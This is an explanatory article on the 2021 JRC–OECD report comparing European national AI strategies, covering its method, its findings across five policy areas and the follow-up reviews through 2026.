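# National Strategies on Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective (JRC–OECD report, 2021 edition)

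## How the report came about and how it compares countries (2018 to June 2021)

*National strategies on Artificial Intelligence: A European perspective*, 2021 edition, compares what European governments were doing about artificial intelligence (AI) up to 1 June 2021. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, published it on 22 June 2021 with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that collects and compares national policies. Vincent Van Roy and Fiammetta Rossetti of the JRC wrote it with Karine Perset and Laura Galindo-Romero of the OECD. It has a chapter on each of 29 countries: the 27 Member States of the European Union (EU), Norway and Switzerland. The overview table omits Switzerland because its government did not intend to publish a national AI strategy.

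A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out a country's aims and measures for AI. Some are broad statements of vision, while others are action plans with dates and budgets. Only a few European countries had one in 2018. The report came from the European Commission's effort to get the other countries to write strategies, and then to track the strategies.

### From a declaration to a survey

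On 10 April 2018, 25 European countries signed a declaration of cooperation on AI, according to the European Commission's notice *EU Member States sign up to cooperate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Signing was voluntary. Later official documents, including the 2021 edition, list all Member States and Norway as signatories, so the remaining governments presumably joined afterwards. Two weeks after the declaration, the Commission published a European approach to AI and proposed drawing up a joint plan with the Member States before the end of the year.

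The result was the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), dated 7 December. The Member States, Norway and Switzerland agreed to keep it as a rolling plan with a yearly review, which helps explain why the report later includes the two non-members. In the plan, the Commission encouraged every Member State to have a national AI strategy or programme by mid-2019, or to add AI to an existing strategy. Each document was to outline investment levels and implementation measures, but each government could decide its form, other contents and governance. France, Finland, Sweden, the United Kingdom and Germany already had strategies devoted to AI.

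That freedom probably made the plan easier to accept, but it also meant that the strategies had no common format for later comparison. By February 2019, Agence Europe was reporting in *Delay in development of national strategies on artificial intelligence* (2019) that some countries, including Ireland, would miss the deadline. Ireland was still drafting its strategy in June 2021.

The Commission gave the monitoring work to AI Watch, a service it launched in the same month as the plan. The JRC runs AI Watch with the Commission's digital policy department, DG CONNECT. Besides national strategies, AI Watch covers industrial and research capacity, the uptake of AI and its use in public services, according to the European Commission's *AI Watch 2019 Activity Report*.

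The first AI Watch review of those strategies appeared in February 2020. Van Roy (2020), in *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence*, covered 28 countries, including the United Kingdom because the survey described the situation in 2019. Sixteen had published a strategy, five had a final draft, Hungary had an action plan and six were still preparing. Van Roy promised yearly updates with benchmarking indicators and an assessment of how far governments had adopted the actions recommended in the Coordinated Plan. The 2021 edition has an eight-page comparative section and some 120 pages of country reports, but no chapter on benchmarking indicators or on the adoption of those actions.

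Between the two editions, the European Commission revised the plan. Its *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence 2021 Review* (2021) came out on 21 April 2021, the same day as the proposal for the EU's AI Act, and shifted the emphasis from writing strategies to carrying them out. The Commission "strongly encouraged" Member States to review and update their strategies as necessary, so that the actions and investments in them would be fully realised, and to inform it of their progress. For the state of national strategies, it referred readers to the JRC's "forthcoming" AI Watch report, which is the 2021 edition. The review also has a short appendix on these strategies, and Van Roy and colleagues present their report as a deeper and more structured supplement to it.

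### Gathering and checking the material

The JRC and the OECD jointly collect national AI policies in the EC-OECD database, which they started to build in 2019. When the European Commission (2020) announced the cooperation that February, the database held more than 300 policies and strategies from nearly 60 countries. By June 2021 it held over 650 from more than 60 countries. These totals do not separate new policies from fuller reporting of existing ones. The collection has kept growing, and the OECD's *National AI policies & strategies* page listed over 1,000 initiatives in March 2025.

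The database is related to an older survey on science, technology and innovation policy (STIP), which the OECD and the Commission have run every two years since 2015. Governments' answers feed a public portal called STIP Compass. The OECD added one question on AI to the 2019 survey, asking which strategies, plans and other initiatives made up a country's national AI policy (OECD, 2019). Delegates to the OECD's digital economy committee were responsible for the answers.

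This gave the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, the website that hosts the AI database, a ready-made tool. But the survey's categories were broad enough for science policy in general and had no place for features specific to AI. In March 2021 the OECD (2021) therefore proposed to drop the AI question from the next survey and collect AI policies separately, under its digital economy committee. The two collections were to be separate from 2021, but they share a history and some tools, and the OECD planned to keep cross-references between them. The 2021 edition also draws on the earlier arrangement. *EC-OECD monitoring of AI developments* (Desruelle, 2021), a presentation given at the launch, lists the STIP Compass survey among the edition's sources, along with public information and contact with the countries.

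The JRC then did the analysis, with contributions from the OECD. National representatives read the material on their countries and sent comments or further information. After the authors revised the text, the representatives gave it what Van Roy and colleagues call a "formal validation". Desruelle specifies that the countries validated their own chapters. Representatives of the same countries also sit on the AI Watch Steering Group, which gives the service strategic guidance and follows its work, including this report.

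Governments were therefore involved at every stage except the analysis. This is an advantage in some ways, because an official in the responsible ministry can correct a date or supply a missing programme faster than any outside researcher. The 2021 edition corrects its predecessor in places. For example, the 2020 survey dated Sweden's strategy to May 2019, although the Commission had already counted it in the December 2018 plan; the 2021 edition gives May 2018. Some errors remain, including a sentence that gives the number of Member States with final drafts as eight but lists only seven.

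The weakness of the procedure is that the same official has little reason to add that a programme has stalled. The report describes no step that brings in an auditor, a researcher or a company that could point this out.

### Five headings for comparison

To compare strategies that share no format, the authors sort each country's measures under five headings, which they call policy areas:

- Human capital covers education in using and developing AI: school and university courses, training for people already in work, and efforts to forecast which skills the labour market will need.
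- From the lab to the market covers support for research and innovation, both for business growth and for more efficient public services. It includes facilities for testing new AI products.
- Networking covers collaboration within and between the public and private sectors, measures to attract foreign talent and firms, and work to spread AI, such as publicity campaigns and maps of who is active in the field.
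- Regulation covers ethical guidelines, changes to the law and technical standards.
- Infrastructure covers the collection, use and sharing of data, and digital and telecommunications networks.

These headings overlap. In the 2020 framework, Van Roy placed "innovation sandboxes", a tool for trying out new applications, under the lab-to-market heading. The summary of the 2021 edition mentions regulatory sandboxes together with new legislation. Such sandboxes are controlled settings for testing AI under supervision, with some rules temporarily eased. The summary also mentions national AI research centres next to education, but the body of the report puts them under the lab-to-market heading. Counts of measures by heading would therefore depend on such choices.

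The 2021 edition adds a section on two societal challenges, climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic. This followed the EU's agenda at the time. The report cites the European Green Deal (the EU's climate programme) and the EU's recovery fund, which set aside 20% of its money for digital purposes, including AI.

The five headings predate that agenda. Van Roy derived them for the 2020 survey by reading the strategies governments had already published and looking for the elements they shared. The 2021 edition keeps the method and the headings, and describes the headings only as "consistent with" the actions in the Coordinated Plan and with the OECD's recommendations to governments.

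The second of those claims is easier to accept. The OECD AI Principles, which member countries adopted in May 2019, consist of five values for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments. *An overview of national AI strategies and policies* (Galindo, Perset and Sheeka, 2021) summarises the recommendations: invest in research and development, build digital infrastructure and ways to share data, create a policy environment that allows trustworthy AI to be deployed, equip people with skills, and cooperate across borders and sectors. The first four each match a heading almost exactly. The fifth, cooperation, only partly matches networking, which is more about domestic partnerships and attracting talent than about governing AI jointly across borders.

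The fit with the plan is looser, at least in its revised form. The Commission arranged the 2021 review in four pillars and 17 chapters, more than a year after Van Roy had settled the headings. Matching them by content gives roughly this:

| Pillar of the 2021 review | Closest headings in the 2021 edition | Topics with no heading of their own |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling conditions for AI | Infrastructure | Sharing of policy insights |
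| Excellence from the lab to the market | From the lab to the market; networking | None |
| AI that works for people | Human capital; regulation | Promoting the EU's approach abroad |
| Leadership in high-impact sectors | Section on climate and COVID-19; from the lab to the market (for public services) | Robotics; law enforcement, migration and asylum; mobility; agriculture |

Most of the mismatch is in the last row. The review has seven chapters on particular sectors, while the report's headings describe kinds of policy, so a measure on farm robots could appear under research funding, testing or data. Health is treated separately only where it relates to the pandemic. Van Roy and colleagues still name agriculture and transport among the sectors that governments most often prioritise, and they mention autonomous driving when they discuss new laws. But a reader who wants to know what 29 governments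 planned for policing or border control would have to search the country chapters one by one.

### Reported measures and actual results

The report was meant to help policy makers compare their own strategy with others and find partners, and to support the Commission's monitoring of the Coordinated Plan. Its design works well for the first aim. An official can look up which countries reported retraining schemes or test facilities, in wording approved by the governments concerned. However, a missing entry may mean either that a government had no such policy or that nobody reported one.

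The second aim, monitoring a plan, is more demanding because it means finding out whether governments did what they announced. The data collection was poorly suited to this. On the standard form of the 2019 survey, respondents had to give a measure's yearly budget as a range, but they could leave blank whether it had been evaluated. In its February 2023 guidance for national contacts, the OECD still asks each government to enter its own initiatives and say whether they have been evaluated.

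Budget figures are hardly a better basis for comparing countries. Galindo, Perset and Sheeka noted in 2021 that no comprehensive method yet existed for tracking and comparing what countries spend on AI research. All three also worked on the 2021 edition, Galindo and Perset as authors and Sheeka as a contributor. A budget figure in a country chapter is best read as a commitment, and comparing it with another country's figure is risky.

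The report shows which measures governments said they had taken or planned by 1 June 2021, but not whether they carried them out or whether the measures did any good. Van Roy and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their work a "starting point" and asking for "deep dives" in each country into how policies were implemented and how they affected the economy and society. The Commission and the OECD later signed an agreement that covered part of this work. In May 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed among the agreement's results an assessment of how the revised plan had been implemented, again through Member States' policies and strategic plans.

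## What the report found across Europe in June 2021

By 1 June 2021, 20 of the 27 Member States and Norway had published a national AI strategy. The other seven Member States were drafting one: Austria, Belgium, Croatia, Greece, Ireland, Italy and Romania. Switzerland planned no strategy. The text of the 2021 edition mistakenly gives the number of Member States drafting a strategy as eight, but its overview table marks only these seven as in progress.

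### Who had a strategy

Arranged by year, the dates in the overview table look like this:

| Year | Countries that published a strategy |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Finland |
| 2018 | France, Germany, Sweden |
| 2019 | Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Portugal, Slovakia |
| 2020 | Bulgaria, Cyprus, Hungary, Latvia, Norway, Poland, Spain |
| 2021, to 1 June | Slovenia |

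Going by these dates, nine Member States met the Coordinated Plan's mid-2019 target. Five countries had published strategies since the previous survey in February 2020: Hungary in September 2020; Bulgaria, Poland and Spain by the end of that year; and Slovenia in May 2021.

Three countries had also revised their strategies, in quite different ways. Germany adopted a full update in December 2020, with new measures up to 2022 and more money. Finland launched the Artificial Intelligence 4.0 programme in November 2020 to bring AI into companies, especially small and medium-sized ones. Cyprus's "last update", in June 2020, was a call for tenders to write an action plan for the strategy it had published in January.

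The 20 national strategies took quite different forms. Bulgaria, Estonia and Hungary had action plans with milestones and time frames, Luxembourg had a vision paper, and Slovakia had put AI into a wider strategy for digital transformation. Some countries without a national strategy still had a good deal of AI policy. Belgium's national strategy was still a draft, but Flanders had been running its own AI action plan since March 2019. In Switzerland, a federal working group had reported on AI in 17 fields, from farming to justice, and the government had adopted guidelines on AI for its own administration.

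Adoption is the only finding that a reader can check country by country in a table. For the five policy areas, Van Roy and colleagues mostly wrote "most", "many" or "several" without giving a count. "Most" should mean at least 15 of the 29 countries, but "many" has no minimum, and neither word identifies the missing countries. They also wrote in the summary that all governments support education reforms, although the Austrian and Greek chapters have no section on education. Their findings are more useful where they named countries, because a reader can look those up in the country chapters.

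### Education and skills

To develop human capital, countries commonly planned to add AI to every level of education. Schools would teach digital skills and some AI, often together with problem solving and creative thinking. Universities would offer new AI degrees and more places in science and technology, and most countries also planned training for teachers. For adults, there were online courses and training at work. Plans to forecast which skills employers would need were much less developed.

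Countries' education plans differed in whom they aimed to reach and whether they set numerical targets. Germany planned at least 100 additional professorships in AI. Denmark wanted 20% more students in science and technology by 2028, or about 10,000 people. Hungary intended to teach 100,000 people the basics of AI and to raise awareness among a million people through exhibitions and a website. Luxembourg recommended reforms to secondary, higher and vocational education but set no comparable target.

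Finland's *Elements of AI* was the report's main example of teaching the general public. The University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor created this free online series, which has an introductory course and a more advanced one on building AI. The original goal was to train 1% of Finns. By the time of the report, more than 100,000 people had taken part, which Van Roy and colleagues put at over 2% of the population. That figure is not quite comparable with the goal because it counts everyone who took part, and the report does not include the number who finished.

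The course also spread abroad. Estonia launched a version in its own language in November 2019 and Norway followed in 2020, while Finland was having the introductory course translated into all the languages of the EU. The course was one of the few measures in the report that other governments had visibly adopted from a neighbour. But Finland's own needs went well beyond an introductory course. A Finnish government report estimated that about one million Finns would need new or additional skills as occupations changed.

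### From research to products

According to Van Roy and colleagues, a "large majority" of the 29 countries had set up national AI research centres or were setting them up. The phrase covers both existing and planned centres, so it doesn't show how many were open.

Countries organised their centres differently. Finland had one national centre, which promoted research and the use of AI in companies. France had created four institutes in 2019, in Toulouse, Nice, Grenoble and Paris. They were based in universities and had specialities linked to the regional economy. The French state matched private partners' contributions to joint research programmes euro for euro. Germany had six centres and wanted a network of at least twelve centres and application hubs. Some countries chose a narrower subject, such as cybersecurity for AI systems in Poland or autonomous vehicles and machines in one of Hungary's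 laboratories.

To help companies turn research into products, many governments added AI programmes to general instruments such as innovation vouchers, seed capital and venture capital. The report names Belgium, Malta and Sweden as countries with dedicated AI programmes for young companies, though its country chapters only partly support this. Malta's YouStartIT was an accelerator for new businesses, but Sweden's scheme was open to small and medium-sized companies of any age, as well as public organisations, and paid up to SEK 500,000 (about EUR 48,800) for their first AI project.

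In Belgium, the Walloon region ran a series of programmes for companies new to AI, both young and established. Under Start AI, an expert spent three days helping a company find possible uses for AI and estimate the return, and drew up an action plan. More than 60 companies had taken part. Tremplin AI then supported trial versions of promising ideas, 19 from single firms and eight from groups of firms. In April 2021 the region added a third programme, Cap AI, for companies ready to bring a product to market.

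Most countries also wanted more AI in public administration. Estonia had one of the more practical methods. Its government commissioned basic AI components, made them freely available and let each public body train them further on its own data. Five were available in 2021, including tools for machine translation, speech recognition and speech synthesis. An agency that wanted to transcribe calls, for instance, could adapt the shared speech recogniser instead of buying or building its own.

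Most strategies singled out priority sectors. The ones that came up most often were manufacturing, agriculture, healthcare, transport and energy, but the report does not give the number of countries behind each. Four of the country chapters show how much the lists varied:

| Country | Priority sectors |
|---|---|
| Denmark | Healthcare; energy and utilities; agriculture; transport |
| France | Health; transport; environment; defence and security |
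| Germany (2020 update) | Healthcare; environment and climate; aerospace; mobility |
| Hungary | Manufacturing; healthcare; agriculture; public administration; transportation; logistics; energy |

Health and transport appear in all four lists, if German "mobility" counts as transport. Manufacturing appears only in Hungary's, which is a little surprising because it comes first in the report's own list. But a country could have a policy for a sector it didn't list as a priority. Germany, for example, had a separate platform for digital industry.

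Several governments also made language technology a priority, because chatbots and voice assistants for public services have to work in the national language. Van Roy and colleagues gave Denmark, Norway, Portugal, Slovakia and Spain as examples. In June 2020, Denmark opened a website that describes existing Danish language resources so that developers can find them. It also planned a central word register and a collection of transcribed speech. The interest extended to widely spoken languages, as Spain's LEIA project promoted the use of Spanish in the digital world. Malta also planned to invest in Maltese language resources, and Lithuania was preparing similar support.

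### Hubs, maps and foreign talent

Countries usually promoted networking through digital innovation hubs and programmes that brought companies, researchers and public bodies together. A digital innovation hub is a centre where companies, mainly smaller ones, can get advice on new technology and often test it. According to the report, all 29 countries supported such hubs, but the hubs were at different stages. The Czech Republic had eight fully operating in April 2021 and four in preparation. Estonia's AI and robotics hub was due to open in June 2021 and offer smaller companies its services for free.

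The report lists six countries that had mapped who was working on AI: Belgium, the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Poland and Spain. Germany's map covered applications as well as research institutions and hubs, and the Czech one included companies and universities. Finland's was a regularly updated list of leading AI companies. The German and Czech maps would have been more useful to a foreign university looking for a research partner.

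Countries differed more in how they tried to attract people from abroad. The Czech Republic, Finland, Italy, Malta, Portugal and Spain offered or were introducing start-up visas or faster procedures for skilled workers. The Czech plan would let foreign researchers stay for nine months after a contract ended to look for another job. Germany set aside additional Alexander von Humboldt Professorships for AI, each worth EUR 5 million. Malta planned to spend EUR 1 million a year on promotion campaigns and outreach about AI.

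Member States differed more in their international cooperation than in their cooperation at home. Seven belonged to the Global Partnership on AI in May 2021: France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovenia and Spain. The partnership brings governments together with experts from industry, universities and civil society to work on the responsible use of AI.

### Ethics rules and new laws

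The most common regulatory step was to set up a committee or council on AI ethics, which many governments had done, according to the report. Denmark set up an independent Data Ethics Council in May 2019 and France a pilot committee in early 2020, while Cyprus had only proposed a committee. These bodies mostly gave advice. Governments differed more in the other measures they took, such as those in Malta and Denmark.

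Malta created a certificate for AI systems. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority, a public body, was to award it to applicants who had developed their system in an ethical, transparent and socially responsible way. The certificate was part of a framework with four principles: human autonomy, preventing harm, fairness and explicability. Applying was voluntary, but companies had a commercial reason to do so, because the certificate showed customers that a public authority had approved the system.

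Denmark amended its Financial Statements Act to require its largest companies to report each year on their data ethics policy or explain why they had none. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2021. The comparative section of the 2021 edition calls this a law on "data ethics compliance", which makes it sound stricter than it was, since a company could comply without having a policy. Still, the law covered firms that would never have applied for a certificate.

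In the comparative section, Van Roy and colleagues also wrote that Denmark and Germany had adopted quality labels like Malta's. According to the Danish chapter, however, the country's seal for cybersecurity and data ethics was due to launch later in 2021, and the German chapter does not mention a label. The comparative section may therefore count a planned measure as adopted.

Most new legislation covered specific fields, such as health data, automated decisions by public authorities or self-driving vehicles. The report lists Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Germany, Lithuania and Spain among the countries that allowed tests of automated vehicles on public roads. Denmark had also done so in 2017, and the Netherlands had allowed tests without a driver in the car since July 2019, which brings the total to at least eight. Estonia planned no AI-specific law and wanted to amend its existing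 act on administrative procedure instead. Many governments were relying on the EU for a general framework, which the Commission had proposed only six weeks before the report's cut-off date. Several also announced regulatory sandboxes, but few had made much progress on them.

### Data and computing power

Open data portals were the most widespread measure in the comparison. All 29 countries had one, generally to give the public free access to government data and encourage people to reuse it. This count does not measure the portals' quality. Lithuania's government found its own portal hard to use because a large share of the data was in closed formats, and it wanted a central hub with enforced standards instead. Besides its portal, Estonia was working on data management, with a catalogue of all public registries and plans for a chief data officer in various ministries, possibly all of them.

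Many strategies referred to the European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the EU and participating countries jointly fund supercomputers. It had chosen eight sites: Sofia in Bulgaria, Ostrava in the Czech Republic, Kajaani in Finland, Bologna in Italy, Bissen in Luxembourg, Minho in Portugal, Maribor in Slovenia and Barcelona in Spain. Countries with a site did not necessarily have more computing power than their neighbours. Luxembourg's machine, MeluXina, was to perform a little over ten million billion calculations per second. France had no site on the list, but its national supercomputer for AI, Jean Zay, already had nearly three times that capacity.

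The MeluXina entry also shows that parts of the report were out of date when it appeared. The Luxembourg chapter still listed the machine as due to start work in "early 2021", and the Belgian chapter listed the national strategy as due in the first quarter of that year.

### Climate change and COVID-19

On climate and the environment, governments mainly funded research and opened up data. Germany's programme, called Lighthouses of AI for Environment, Climate, Nature and Resources, had EUR 40 million from August 2019. It funded applied projects on subjects such as energy efficiency, water management and species protection, each lasting up to three years and receiving at most EUR 3 million. In April 2020, Sweden invited proposals for AI projects that would help the country reach net zero emissions by 2045 or adapt to climate change.

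The third prominent example in the 2021 edition, a Lithuanian call on green industry innovation, is a weaker example because its subjects included biotechnology, recycled materials and the automation of production, and AI was at most one possible method. According to its chapter, Greece had no policy initiatives on AI and climate.

Some projects were modest and concrete. The Estonian Environment Agency was about to start work on software that recognises wild animals in trail camera photographs. Staff had needed 33 hours to go through 46,000 pictures by hand, and the agency expected the software to do it in one or two hours. Another Estonian project, completed in July 2020, used satellite images and machine learning to map the height, volume and tree species of forests. The Dutch weather institute had been sharing its data and expertise with partners through a laboratory since 2016, three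 years before the Netherlands had an AI strategy.

COVID-19 sped up spending, but the share that went to AI is hard to work out because the sums announced also cover other work. Denmark put DKK 150 million (about EUR 20 million) into research and development against the virus. Only part of this supported AI projects, including one that predicted which patients would need intensive care. In August 2020, the European Commission announced EUR 128 million for 23 research projects, also for the pandemic response in general.

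The first tools to reach the public were mostly chatbots. The Czech Republic, Estonia and Lithuania launched assistants that answered written questions about the virus and the official rules. Lithuania's ViLTė, which worked in Lithuanian and English, grew out of a hackathon, a short competition to develop software. France had a telephone assistant, AlloCOVID, that could handle more than a thousand calls at once.

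Hospitals and researchers worked on diagnosing and treating COVID-19. The Netherlands Cancer Institute got more than 30 other European hospitals to contribute lung scans for a model that would detect the disease within seconds. An EU-funded project, Exscalate4CoV, used supercomputers in Bologna, Barcelona and Jülich to look for possible drugs. The country chapters also list projects less closely connected to AI, including a Finnish contact-tracing app that used Bluetooth and a Maltese robot that could process 800 tests a day. The report does not include usage or accuracy figures for the chatbots or the lung-scan model.

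## The gaps named in 2021 and what later reviews found, to 2026

In the 2021 edition, Van Roy and colleagues mention five gaps in brief remarks scattered through the report. Seven Member States had not published a strategy. Measures on the wider labour market were "at a very early stage of development", and regulatory sandboxes were "at an embryonic stage in most countries". Hardly any degree programmes combined AI with environmental subjects. Little was known about how governments were carrying out their policies or what the policies achieved.

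These gaps can be traced through three later reviews. The JRC published the next edition in 2022 (Jorge Ricart, Van Roy et al.). It replaced the five policy areas with the pillars of the Commission's 2021 review, converted the text of the strategies into tables with counts, and added a chapter on investment. Its information runs to 1 February 2022.

The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's finances, published its Special Report 08/2024 in May 2024. The audit was mainly about the Commission rather than the Member States. It assessed how effectively the Commission had coordinated the EU's AI plans and carried out EU-funded measures (Pingen, 2024, *European Court of Auditors' Special Report on EU Efforts*). The auditors also surveyed the 27 national authorities that coordinate AI policy (Kroet, 2024, *Commission should invest more in AI, auditors say*).

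The OECD published the most recent review, *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, on 10 November 2025. All 27 Member States answered the OECD's survey and 23 took part in interviews. The cut-off date was December 2024, although the OECD added some developments from 2025. The review did not include Norway or Switzerland.

### The seven missing strategies

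In June 2021, all seven Member States without a strategy had final drafts and intended to publish them by the end of the year, and three of them did. The table combines dates from the 2022 edition and the OECD's *Set enabling conditions for AI development and uptake in the European Union*, a chapter of the 2025 report.

| Country | Strategy published | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | July 2021 | Revised in 2024 |
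| Austria | August 2021 | Implementation plan added in 2024 |
| Italy | November 2021 | Revised in 2024 |
| Belgium | 2022 | None listed |
| Romania | 2024 | Covers 2024 to 2027 |
| Croatia | Not by December 2024 | In development |
| Greece | Not by December 2024 | In development; government adopted a "blueprint" in 2024 |

The two reviews differ on Italy, whose strategy the OECD dates to 2020. The 2022 edition's reference list includes both a 2020 strategy document from an Italian ministry and the programme of November 2021, so the OECD probably counted the earlier document. By the OECD's date, Italy would already have had a strategy in June 2021.

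The reported totals were 20 strategies in June 2021, 23 in February 2022 and 24 in December 2024. Belgium and Romania both adopted strategies between the last two counts, but the total rose by only one because Slovakia was no longer included. The JRC had counted Slovakia's 2019 plans for digital transformation as a national AI strategy, while the OECD lists the country as still combining its key documents into one. Without Slovakia, and with the JRC's date for Italy, the total rose from 19 in June 2021 to 24 in December 2024.

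This may also explain why the European Court of Auditors reported in May 2024 that four countries had no AI strategy. These were presumably Croatia, Greece, Slovakia and Romania, though Romania adopted one that year.

Jorge Ricart and colleagues noticed that strategies published after the 2021 review were more alike in structure, goals and mechanisms, which was one advantage of publishing late. Italy made alignment with the revised plan one of its guiding principles.

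By 2024, outdated strategies were becoming a bigger problem than missing ones, so the number of countries with a strategy was less informative than in 2021. The 24 include Latvia's 2020 strategy, which the OECD describes as "considered outdated". Latvia, Cyprus, Hungary, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Slovenia were updating theirs, and Luxembourg launched a new one in May 2025. About half of the Member States said that generative AI had prompted them to revise their strategies.

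### Labour-market measures

Van Roy and colleagues found training measures almost everywhere, but only a few measures that dealt with broader changes in the labour market. The Czech Republic intended to monitor the labour market to improve career guidance and retraining. Sweden had a pilot project to identify the skills people would need to use AI and similar technologies. Germany already had an observatory for AI in work and society, and supported an OECD research programme on the same subject.

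Later reviews cover training in more detail. The 2022 edition found that skills policies focused mainly on universities and retraining adults, and that only a few countries had a way to assess their impact. Poland planned its own labour-market observatory. The OECD counted 12 Member States with structured, AI-specific training schemes at the end of 2024, and at least 14 with national strategies that had AI literacy as a key pillar.

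There is no measure of whether governments had become better at forecasting skill needs, because neither the summary of the 2022 edition nor the OECD's overview gives the number of countries that forecast them. The OECD's chapter on skills, *Ensuring AI technologies work for people*, covers schools, universities, digital training and attracting talent. The OECD also found that relatively few countries systematically monitored AI courses and graduate numbers, and a government that does not know how many AI specialists it trains can hardly tell whether employers will have too few.

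### Sandboxes and test facilities

The 2021 edition is slightly inconsistent about sandboxes. It describes several governments as "setting up" sandboxes in the summary, but many as only "considering" them in the comparative section. Its examples also fit the term loosely. Germany planned sandboxes and test sites, but the only one named is a digital test stretch on the A9 motorway. Italy's working scheme, Sperimentazione Italia, was for innovative products in general.

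Jorge Ricart and colleagues reported that, by February 2022, roughly half of the countries had or planned sandboxes, while a "vast majority" had committed to test facilities, mostly for particular sectors such as transport, healthcare and agriculture. The difference is unsurprising, since a test facility needs money and equipment, but a sandbox also needs a regulator willing to relax a rule. Because the count combines existing and planned sandboxes, it doesn't measure how many companies could have used one.

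The OECD's overview says governments were still developing sandboxes for AI in public administration, and gives no total. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act already had an article on sandboxes, and the version the EU adopted in June 2024 requires each Member State to set up at least one or take part in a shared one. A new sandbox is therefore no longer good evidence of a government's own initiative.

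A related dispute concerns the test facilities that the EU funds. The European Court of Auditors found that these facilities, shared data spaces and an online platform for AI tools had been slow to start. In its published replies to the audit, the European Commission described the test facilities and the platform as "fully operational as of March 2024". A few pages later, it came close to the auditors' finding, writing that both were among several elements in "different phases of implementation", with benefits to come over the following months and years.

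### Courses on AI and the environment

A footnote in the 2021 edition refers to an earlier JRC survey of university courses for 2019–20, which found only one programme that combined AI with environmental issues among 1,032 AI education programmes. Van Roy and colleagues cited it to support their remark that governments seemed to pay little attention to such programmes.

The number has two limits. The survey also covered the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia, and the footnote does not separate European programmes from the rest. The number also counts only whole programmes, so a student on an ordinary AI degree could still have taken a module on climate modelling.

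None of the later reviews' summaries repeats the count. They do have figures for neighbouring subjects:

- In the 2022 edition, 17 countries were planning or carrying out measures on AI for sustainability.
- In the OECD's report, 15 Member States had initiatives that used AI for purposes such as saving energy, managing waste and coping with disasters.
- Seven Member States told the OECD about measures to reduce the environmental footprint of AI itself, for example by making models and data centres more efficient.

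The JRC's count included Norway, Switzerland and planned measures, so the fall from 17 to 15 doesn't mean that interest declined. In teaching, the OECD found growing efforts to bring AI into other university subjects. Its examples include the humanities, business and governance, but not environmental science. Universities may well have added such programmes since 2020, but these reviews provide no evidence either way.

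### Budgets, evaluations and results

Later reviews have responded most fully to the request for "deep dives" into implementation. The OECD prepared a note on every Member State except Estonia, whose survey answers contained too little information. National authorities validated the notes. The report also covers budgets, monitoring and evaluation, which the 2021 edition discussed only country by country.

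In 2022, all countries agreed that evaluation was important, but Jorge Ricart and colleagues found lists of performance indicators only in Finland, France and Hungary. The OECD later named eight countries that were tracking indicators for their AI strategies or planning to: Austria, Czechia, Estonia, France, Malta, Romania, Slovenia and Spain. France is the only country in both groups. Finland had moved AI into its general digital strategy, without dedicated indicators, and the OECD had no information on monitoring in Hungary.

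Some governments can now report in detail on what they have done. Austria had completed 55 of the 65 measures in its implementation plan, but this count does not show whether companies or citizens benefited. Malta was tracking 72 action points. Spain reviewed its project indicators quarterly and reported to its Council of Ministers annually.

More than half of the Member States told the OECD that they had evaluated their strategies. Some checked which measures were under way, while others studied one part of the strategy thoroughly. Relatively few published the results. In France, an outside body, the national Court of Auditors, examined the research part of the strategy in 2023. In Germany, the three ministries in charge evaluated the strategy themselves in 2023 and 2024, and asked the OECD to compare the country's AI sector with those of other countries.

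The OECD found that only 12 of the 27 Member States had a dedicated budget for their AI strategy. That count may be slightly too high, because the accompanying table gives annual amounts for exactly 12 countries, including Italy, which it describes as having no dedicated budget. Cyprus and Malta each reported EUR 2.5 million a year, Germany reported between EUR 482.8 million and EUR 625 million, and France reported EUR 250 million for its strategy and another EUR 750 million from other sources. Most of the amounts in the table are commitments, and some may include EU or private money.

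Germany and Spain also reported actual spending. By 2024, Germany had spent EUR 3.38 billion of the EUR 5 billion it had planned for 2018 to 2025. Spain had spent EUR 390 million of EUR 500 million. Spending figures are much more useful for judging implementation than the announced budgets in the 2021 edition, but the OECD has them for only a few countries.

According to an estimate in the investment chapter of the 2022 edition, public and private investment in AI in the EU was between EUR 7.9 billion and EUR 9 billion in 2019, less than half of the EU's target of EUR 20 billion a year. If growth continued at the same pace, investment could pass the target by 2025. The estimate used general economic statistics rather than budgets, and more than half of the estimated investment was spending on labour and human capital.

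Jorge Ricart and colleagues warned that the national figures in the same chapter were hard to compare. Some are also wrong. For example, the chapter puts the digital part of Portugal's recovery plan at EUR 2.46 million, although the five components it lists add up to EUR 2.46 billion.

The effects on the economy and society remain the least studied part of this gap. The first volume of the OECD's report covers what governments did. A second volume covers "sector-specific impact", according to The Living Library, and the OECD had planned it as a study of AI uptake in agriculture, healthcare, manufacturing and mobility. Such a study would help measure AI use, but it is harder to show that a national strategy caused that use.

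### "Limited effects" or "on the right track"?

The European Court of Auditors called the EU's plans comprehensive and broadly in line with international best practice. But it said the Commission's coordination with Member States had had only "limited effects" because the Commission lacked the necessary governance tools and information. The Commission had no proper system for monitoring how AI investments performed. It was also unclear how much each country would contribute to the EU's investment targets, so nobody had an overview for the EU as a whole. The auditors cite estimates that the investment gap with the United States more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over EUR 10 billion.

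The European Commission replied that the 2018 plan had evidently succeeded, since 23 countries had adopted strategies, some of them late. It also pointed out that AI Watch had monitored the plan from the beginning, "in particular on the adoption of national AI strategies", but this does not answer the criticism about investment. The Commission did accept that it should monitor the plan regularly and reassess the targets. It had begun developing a new monitoring framework in 2023, and the OECD's report is one result.

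The Commission rejected the auditors' recommendation to agree on investment targets for each country, arguing that national targets could fragment the EU's efforts and lead several governments to pay for the same research in popular areas such as generative AI. Duplication is a real danger, but a target for total spending would still leave open which subjects a country funds. Without agreed national targets, it also remains difficult to tell which countries are investing too little.

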